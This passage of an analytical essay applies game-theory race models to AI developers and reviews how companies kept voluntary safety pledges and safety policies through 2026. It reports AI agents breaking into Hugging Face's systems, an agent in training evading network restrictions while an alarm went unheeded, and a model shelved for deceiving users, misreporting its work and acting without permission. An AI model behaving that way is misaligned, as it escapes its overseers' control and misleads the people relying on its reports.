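Baliga and Sjöström then let both countries say "Hawk" or "Dove" before choosing. They found an equilibrium in which some countries prefer to say "Hawk", even though this is cheap talk and it seems that every country should say "Dove", whatever it plans to do, and ignore what the other says. If both say "Hawk", neither builds. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", only those with very low costs build. The table shows the solution for the original example.

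| Cost of building | Share of countries (rounded) | What they say | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.72 | 7% | Dove | To face an unarmed rival |
| 0.72 to 1.85 | 11% | Hawk | To do the same as the rival |
| Above 1.85 | 81% | Dove | To avoid building |

After two countries have both said "Dove", each sees an 8 percent chance that the other will build. That risk would make any country with a cost below 1.7 build too. But every country with a cost between 0.72 and 1.85 said "Hawk", so the risk draws no one new into the race. Neither country builds in 68 percent of pairings, whereas without talk both always did. In about 12 percent of pairings, a country that falsely said "Dove" arms against one that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström compare such countries to Hitler's Germany, which signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that it did not intend to respect.

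This is only a partial defence of safety pledges. Talk works in the model because some countries find it worthwhile to admit that they are fairly tough, whereas the leaders of AI companies have mostly professed caution. The model always has an equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear. Baliga and Sjöström also stress that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The risk that each developer adds

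A developer may also race without fearing its rivals. It weighs its own gain against the risk it adds, and it may treat the risk others create as given. Much of the harm from the added risk falls on other people.

Suppose five developers each have a business worth 100 if nobody races. Each developer that races gains 8, taking 2 from each of the others, and adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would make every business worthless. If all five race, the gains and losses cancel out, and the 15 percent risk of disaster leaves each business worth 85 on average.

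All five would be better off if none of them raced, but none has a reason to stop. If one developer holds back while the other four race, its business falls to 92 and still faces a 12 percent risk, so it is worth about 81 on average, less than the 85 it gets by racing. If the other four hold back, racing alone is worth 108 × 0.97, or almost 105, compared with 100 if it holds back too. Each developer in this example fully counts the possible loss of its own business. Racing would still be its better choice unless each racer added slightly more than 6 percentage points of risk, which would give the five together a 30 percent risk of disaster.

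Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they let the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. With enmity at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, a state that chooses less than complete safety when only the winner's precautions count will choose half as much safety when both sides' precautions count equally. This is because each state is slowed by its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

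Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield replied to this kind of argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that outside pressures also affect companies' payoffs. Customers may avoid a company with a reputation for unsafe products, courts may make it pay for the harm it causes, and regulators may punish it. In the five-developer example, a developer never gains more than 5 by racing, so an expected penalty of 5 would be enough to make every developer hold back, whatever the others did.

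They also listed conditions that make cooperation easier. It is easier when developers trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating together, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by defecting alone, and suffer if everyone defects. In the two-developer example, trust corresponds to the probability p and the other conditions to the four payoffs, so the list covers both improving beliefs and improving incentives.

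The reply is strongest for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. No one can collect damages from a company after a catastrophe that destroys it or the courts. Penalties for the worst risks would have to apply earlier, to careless conduct or near misses, which regulators would have to detect. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield accepted that competition can weaken these incentives, so they thought companies also needed to cooperate.

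### Beliefs about a rival's safety and intentions

Some recent models deal more directly with what rivals believe about each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which players with different beliefs about safety see an extra benefit in winning the race themselves. Suppose each of two developers thinks its own AI would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster and its rival's a 30 percent risk. Cutting corners to win might raise a developer's own risk to 20 percent, and it could still believe it was making the world safer. The two developers can't both be right about which of them is more careful. Unlike the Saudi husbands, who misjudged what their neighbours wanted, these developers could know exactly what their rivals wanted and still race because they doubted their rivals' competence.

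Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied two firms that each fear the other might never stop, however dangerous the race becomes. Stopping is permanent, and the other firm finds out only after a delay. In one numerical example, news of a stop takes an average of two units of time to arrive. If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, both race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop at once or race to the end. Above 17 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows.

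Those thresholds are low because racing is very dangerous in this example, with disaster arriving after one unit of racing on average. If news travels faster, so that the average delay falls from 2 units to 1.25, the lower threshold rises from 9 to 11 percent. Two firms with 10 percent trust could have agreed to stop together before the change, but afterwards each would rather keep racing until it had confirmation that the other had stopped. Faster news also lowers the upper threshold, from 17 to 13 percent, so firms with more trust benefit from it.

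A companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. When the danger is low, firms can't sustain a safe pace. When it is moderate, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, they can still keep to a safe pace, but both firms racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. Two companies that disagree about the danger could therefore also disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

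A firm that keeps to a safe pace must worry that its rival is secretly developing a stronger model. Suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 100 percent a year, while a rival's lowers them at 90 percent. Firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If getting ahead of safety research brings a constant disaster risk of 10 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can keep to the safe pace only if each sees the other's internal progress within about eight months. If the risk is 30 percent a year, the delay can be more than three years. If it is below 5 percent, firms can't keep to the safe pace even if they see each other's progress immediately.

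Disclosing capability often hurt in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms can respond to what they see. Each knows that if it speeds up, its rival will notice and race too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay before a rival notices.

### What the models leave out

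Most of these models assume that the players know the true odds, even when they don't know each other's private information. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, for instance, every country knows exactly how common aggressive countries are. The models can show that a race doesn't require pluralistic ignorance, but not how common pluralistic ignorance is in the AI industry. If developers think that 20 percent of their rivals would race regardless and the true figure is 1 percent, correcting that belief might still help.

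Opinions also differ on how much harm a misaligned superintelligence would cause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats that harm as a known quantity, but suggests that differing beliefs about it could change whether a country would find a moratorium worthwhile. Its model has only two players, who choose once, and the race ends when one succeeds. Real developers release new AI models every few months and can revise their opinions of each other each time.

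In several of the models, developers also cannot change the speed of safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives all players the same fixed rate of learning about safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In practice, frontier developers do much of this research themselves and could spend more on it or share the results. A developer that shared a useful safety method would reduce the danger from its rivals without having to trust them.

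In the models, each company or country is a single decision-maker. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that a real country contains people with very different preferences, some of whom might try to provoke a race. An AI company likewise has researchers who would accept a delay and investors who might not, and its promises may depend on which group prevails.

People may also respond to a race less calmly than the models assume. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to make unsafe choices when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had played unsafely, even when they themselves bore substantial risk. These findings came from exploratory analyses, so they need to be replicated. If they are, seeing that it is far behind may not calm a developer in the way that Emery-Xu and colleagues'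 model predicts.

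## Government-backed pledges and what companies then did

In most of the race models, a developer starts with an estimate of how its rivals will behave. Real developers have had a record to base that estimate on since July 2023, when the largest began making safety promises to governments. The record is hard to interpret because the promises were vague and the companies keep much of the relevant conduct secret.

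### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, President Biden met with seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official fact sheet, archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. The companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They would also help outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

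None of the eight promises covered what a company would do if a test went badly. A company that tested a model, found a serious danger and released it anyway could still claim to have kept its promise to test.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. The two 2023 groups signed slightly different commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company that trailed the leaders might have no obligations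 for a new model until it overtook them.

The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them. The signatories said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the institute this access.

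At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise. The UK government's list included the leading American developers as well as Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. A company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

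The pledge commits companies to hold back, and its text contains no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Companies must assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". They may change their approach if they explain why. They may also withhold information from the public when they judge that publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

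Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise to check. On February 19, 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. METR has since kept a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version shows xAI with only a draft and Nvidia, one of four later signatories, with nothing. Both eventually published frameworks. The table shows the position in a later version.

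| Status on METR's list | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) still listed the same 12 companies as having published safety policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found eight of the 20 signatories in breach, including all three Chinese companies.

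Sources disagree about Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Zhipu as having published a framework and started to implement it. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, may have accepted a document that METR would not count. Its entries also rely partly on companies' own reports. For example, it listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented" based on xAI's survey response.

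Most of the companies that published nothing are some way behind the leaders, so their silence probably matters little to OpenAI or Anthropic. It matters more to them that DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. In the earlier example with four rivals, doubt about one rival was enough to make racing the better choice, and developers can't use a pledge to judge a company that hasn't made it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the 12 published frameworks too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they gave Anthropic's framework the highest score, 35 percent. The lowest score was 8 percent.

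By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped their promises to stop development at certain levels of risk, as 민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* for the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

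### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the commitments. The promise on model weights, for example, became three questions, asking whether the company stores its weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

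Wang and colleagues gave a company a point on a question only if the company's own public documents showed that it had taken the action described. They did not use leaks, journalism or outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. They searched company blogs, technical reports and policies by hand, and used an AI search engine to find documents they might have missed. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. The two agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

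OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53 percent. The table shows the average for each promise.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities and limits | 64% |
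| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study gives Palantir, a data analytics company, no credit for protecting model weights in one place and full marks in another. That promise has the lowest average with either score.

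Some of the scores are less informative than they look. Many companies got full marks for labelling audio and images because they made no models that produced them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent. But some companies got no marks for protecting model weights because they largely do not develop models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

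All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also how they attract customers. None met the standard for helping the public understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. These results are roughly what we would expect if companies keep the promises that suit their business and neglect the others.

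The first seven signatories scored an average of 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the promises may have changed very little, and a rival could not tell from OpenAI's score of 83 percent how much OpenAI would have done without them.

### What silence tells a rival

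A low score can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might reasonably keep the details of its security secret to protect against theft, and it may have no right to reveal what it has shared with a government.

Secrecy probably explains more of the low scores on protecting model weights than on any other promise. The weights are among a developer's most valuable property, and a competitor who stole them would get the product without paying for the research. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to guard them and few to describe how. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because companies have to publicize a reward for it to attract reports. Half of the companies scored zero on that promise, and most of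 those probably had no such scheme for their AI systems.

If a company doesn't say whether it kept a promise, what a rival should infer depends on how often companies that keep the promise say so. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a company has kept its promise, and that no company falsely claims to have done so. If 95 percent of companies that keep the promise say so publicly, the rival should lower its estimate to about 10 percent when the company is silent. If only 10 percent say so, the rival should lower its estimate only to 68 percent.

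In the second case the rival has learned almost nothing, so its opinion barely changes. A more suspicious rival that started at 30 percent would end at 28 percent. The two could disagree about the same company for years without either reasoning incorrectly. Secrecy can therefore preserve false beliefs about rivals, whether too trusting or too suspicious, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which are more common.

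Developers know some things about each other that the public doesn't. Seven of the 16 companies belonged to a forum whose members share information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The association's six members were the six highest scorers, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The developers that already publish the most are therefore probably the best informed about each other, and probably know least about the companies they have most reason to doubt.

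### Two models released without their safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in late March 2025. It did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limitations, until mid-April. Google said that the first version was an experimental release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it intended to publish the card when the model became generally available.

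OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company explained this by saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, complained to them that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

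Both explanations rely on gaps in the promises. Neither the White House fact sheet nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reporting on a model, and neither deals with experimental releases, so Google could be three weeks late without clearly breaking its word. Whether OpenAI broke its word depends on the meaning of "currently" in the July 2023 commitments, which applied to models "more powerful than any currently released models, including GPT-4". If it means July 2023, GPT-4.1, released almost two years later, could easily qualify. If it means the day a new model is released, GPT-4.1 would qualify only if it was more powerful than every model already released.

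Google's choice is what you would expect from a company facing competition. If it had waited three weeks for the model card, customers could not have tried its best model in that time, while rivals went on selling theirs. Competition explains OpenAI's choice less clearly, because writing a report on a model that OpenAI itself considered less than frontier would have taken some staff time but need not have lost it customers. The simpler explanation is that the promise was loose enough for OpenAI to decide that it did not apply.

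Anyone could see on the day of release that Google and OpenAI had each chosen not to publish a report with the model, but rivals could not tell how carefully either company had tested its model. A rival inclined to think badly of Google or OpenAI could assume the tests were hurried, even if they had been thorough.

### OpenAI's partial halt in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns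 from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18.

A separate discovery added to the delay. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

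The halt was expensive, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what it cost. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models, an expense that will continue long after the two-week halt.

The July employee letter had cited intense pressure on companies not to slow down alone. Yet OpenAI slowed down alone while preparing to sell shares to the public, and its closest rival did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, also preparing a share offering, had said days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its safety report. Anthropic may have been right about its own models. But if competition had been as strong as the letter suggested,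 OpenAI would be expected to have made the same argument and continued.

But the halt was limited. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after concluding that it might be critically dangerous. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. Its agents had just shown that its research environment was insecure, and more training there could have led to another break-in. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several of its safety leaders had already gone. OpenAI may have had less to gain than usual from racing during those few weeks, so the halt is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a danger that had not caused an embarrassing public incident.

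Rivals learned about the halt gradually. According to Axios, Altman said soon after the break-in that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In early August, OpenAI told Axios that it was pausing some work on Astra. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of its hacking ability. The full list of what had stopped did not come out until August 18.

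A delay of a few weeks is short by the standards of Fudenberg and Koh's model. In one example, firms could keep to a safe pace if each saw the other's progress within about eight months. But firms in the model observe everything their rivals do, even what the rivals want to hide. OpenAI chose what to disclose, and Anthropic could not check whether the largest training run had stopped.

OpenAI had said publicly that its new monitoring procedures should raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and that for the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Soon afterward, on September 20, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the alarm came after 15 minutes but the run continued for about another two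 and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. It disclosed all this five days after the incident, much faster than in the summer.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The story, which CNA published as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, drew on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes misreported what it had done. It had also continued tasks without asking the user for permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

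Jain described the decision as a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted the assessment that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

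Based on competition alone, one would have expected OpenAI to release the model. Its annual developer conference was a day away, and a more persistent model would have been an obvious thing to show there. The company could also have released the model with a warning, since no law or rival forced it to meet its own standard.

But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. A business that gave such a model access to its files could lose data and blame OpenAI. OpenAI was also still selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less by waiting. A harder test of its concern for safety would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people. GPT-6 Astra may have been closer to that case, and OpenAI released it. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models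 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this decision the same day, so rivals could learn of it almost at once. They could not see the test results or the standard the model had failed, and they knew about the decision only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. If a company quietly drops a dangerous model before announcing it, its rivals won't know, and may assume that the company never holds anything back.

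This would make developers look more reckless to each other than they are, just as silent directors made their boards look more united than they were. But companies can hide carelessness too. At the end of September, the New York Times reported, based on internal company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarised the report. A rival reading only OpenAI's public statements in the spring would have known none of this and might have trusted the company too much.

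### New pledges with the same weakness

In the same week, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another set of commitments at the White House, this time with President Trump. Duball reported that the four-point plan called for independent audits, controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a board committee at each company to review its progress. xAI signed these commitments, though Mowshowitz had found it missing from the July employee letter.

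The plan improves on the 2023 commitments in one way, because an outside auditor could learn things a company would not publish. But nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and continued to oppose federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, described it as a start.

In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to another pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after King Charles III invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* described them as principles for "responsible development" of AI.

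Wang and colleagues had suggested that each company making pledges of this kind publish a report within about six months on what it had done to keep them. On that timetable, the first reports on the September commitments would be due at the end of March 2027. Rivals could then compare what each had done, provided that they also published their auditors' findings.

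## Safety policies that depend on rivals' conduct

The Seoul commitments made no exception for competition, but several companies that signed them have put one into their own safety policies. These exceptions, called competitor clauses, make a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. To write one, a company has to decide what its rivals might do and how it would respond, so these clauses come closer than most public documents to recording what developers expect of one another.

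### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an early commitment of this kind in the *OpenAI Charter*, published in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building such systems first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

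Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows why this could help. In the earlier example of a close race, two teams had public capabilities of 1.3 and 1.0, and the risk of disaster was 70 percent. If the runner-up dropped out and a third team was at 0.4, the lead would grow from 0.3 to 0.9 and the risk would fall to 10 percent. The promise is most valuable in a close race, when a company would also find it hardest to keep.

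OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to success. Two developers who each believe their own AI would be safer, as in the "Saviour's Trap", would never find a rival that qualified. OpenAI has kept competing with every other frontier developer, but that breaks the promise only if OpenAI has judged that one of them qualifies.

### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

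OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous, and allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if it could make existing routes to such harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones.

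OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements in response to another developer's conduct only if it meets four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition limits how far two companies could lower each other's safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 100, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 50 while OpenAI requires 80. OpenAI could drop only to 51. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it couldn't respond by dropping to 45, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. But if a third developer released a comparable model with a score of 20, both companies could fall almost that far. The limit therefore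 depends on the least careful developer, much as one doubtful rival was enough to start a race in the earlier example with four rivals.

The condition about overall risk is looser. Once anyone can download a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second such model may add little danger, and OpenAI could honestly say so. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, and a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to conclude that the added danger is small.

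OpenAI would break the clause by using it secretly, because one of its conditions is that OpenAI acknowledge the adjustment. The framework was seriously tested in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, which might have reached the Critical level. But so soon after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could not easily argue that a rival's carelessness justified lower safeguards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

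Anthropic has changed its policy more than OpenAI has, and has explained the changes at greater length. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic had safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable.

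Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, when a model might help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic had to move from ASL-2 to the stricter ASL-3. If the necessary safeguards weren't ready, it had to wait. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called this a binary trigger, because past a certain threshold Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe.

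The early policies made some allowance for other developers. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the policy's second version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, a promise OpenAI later made.

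The promise changed Anthropic's conduct at least once. According to Anthropic (2026), its engineers developed increasingly accurate classifiers (programs that block dangerous questions and answers) to meet the ASL-3 standard. The company activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025 and found that it could do so alone and at reasonable cost. This is good evidence that Anthropic took the policy seriously when the cost was reasonable, but a rival can't infer from it what Anthropic would have done if compliance had meant falling behind.

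### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a list of precautions that it plans to take whatever its rivals do and a separate list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the precautions that remained unconditional include keeping at least ASL-3 protections at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and publishing details of its models' capabilities and monitoring when those models have the opportunity for high-stakes sabotage.

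Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which people acting separately produce a result that none of them wants. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

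Anthropic changed its rule because of a forecast, withdrawing its promise before the situation it feared had occurred, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted. Anthropic's forecast is hard to check because the company named no rival and did not say what probability counted as "likely enough". Acting early has some merit, since a company that waited might have to abandon its promise in the middle of a crisis. But if the forecast was wrong, it was the kind of mistaken second-order belief that caused the race in version A of the two-developer example.

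The closest thing to a test since then was OpenAI's partial halt in the summer of 2026, which Anthropic did not join. OpenAI still released its next model soon afterwards. That counts slightly against the forecast, but a halt of a few weeks is a poor guide to what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

Anthropic also had reasons that didn't depend on its rivals. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its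 attention to competitiveness and growth.

Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for any company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. If that is right, the old promise could have stopped Anthropic indefinitely even if it had no competitors. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. It considered defining them so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

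The timing allows a less generous interpretation. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic published its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic withdrew its promise just as the promise might have begun to constrain it. That timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but also with the promise never having been firm.

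### When a lone pause makes things worse

Anthropic's defence depends on how much a careful developer reduces the risk from its rivals. Suppose four developers each add 3 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and a fifth, more careful one adds 1. If the fifth developer's research and example reduce each rival's share to 2.5 points, the total risk is 11 points if it stays in the race and 12 if it leaves, so pausing would do harm. If they reduce each rival's share only to 2.9 points, the total is 12.6 points if it stays and 12 if it leaves, so it should pause. Staying lowers the total risk only if it reduces each rival's share by more than 0.25 points.

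Nobody has measured how much one developer's safety policy influences its rivals. Anthropic can point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, although it has since withdrawn a promise in that policy. A strong competitor can also make its rivals hurry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledged that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but "also accelerates the field". A developer that paused could still study its existing models, so the others would not lose all the benefit of its research.

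### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic did not drop the idea of delay entirely. Appendix A of the new policy describes three scenarios in which Anthropic has a duty because of its rivals' position or conduct. The table follows the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and that wording has not changed since February. "Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

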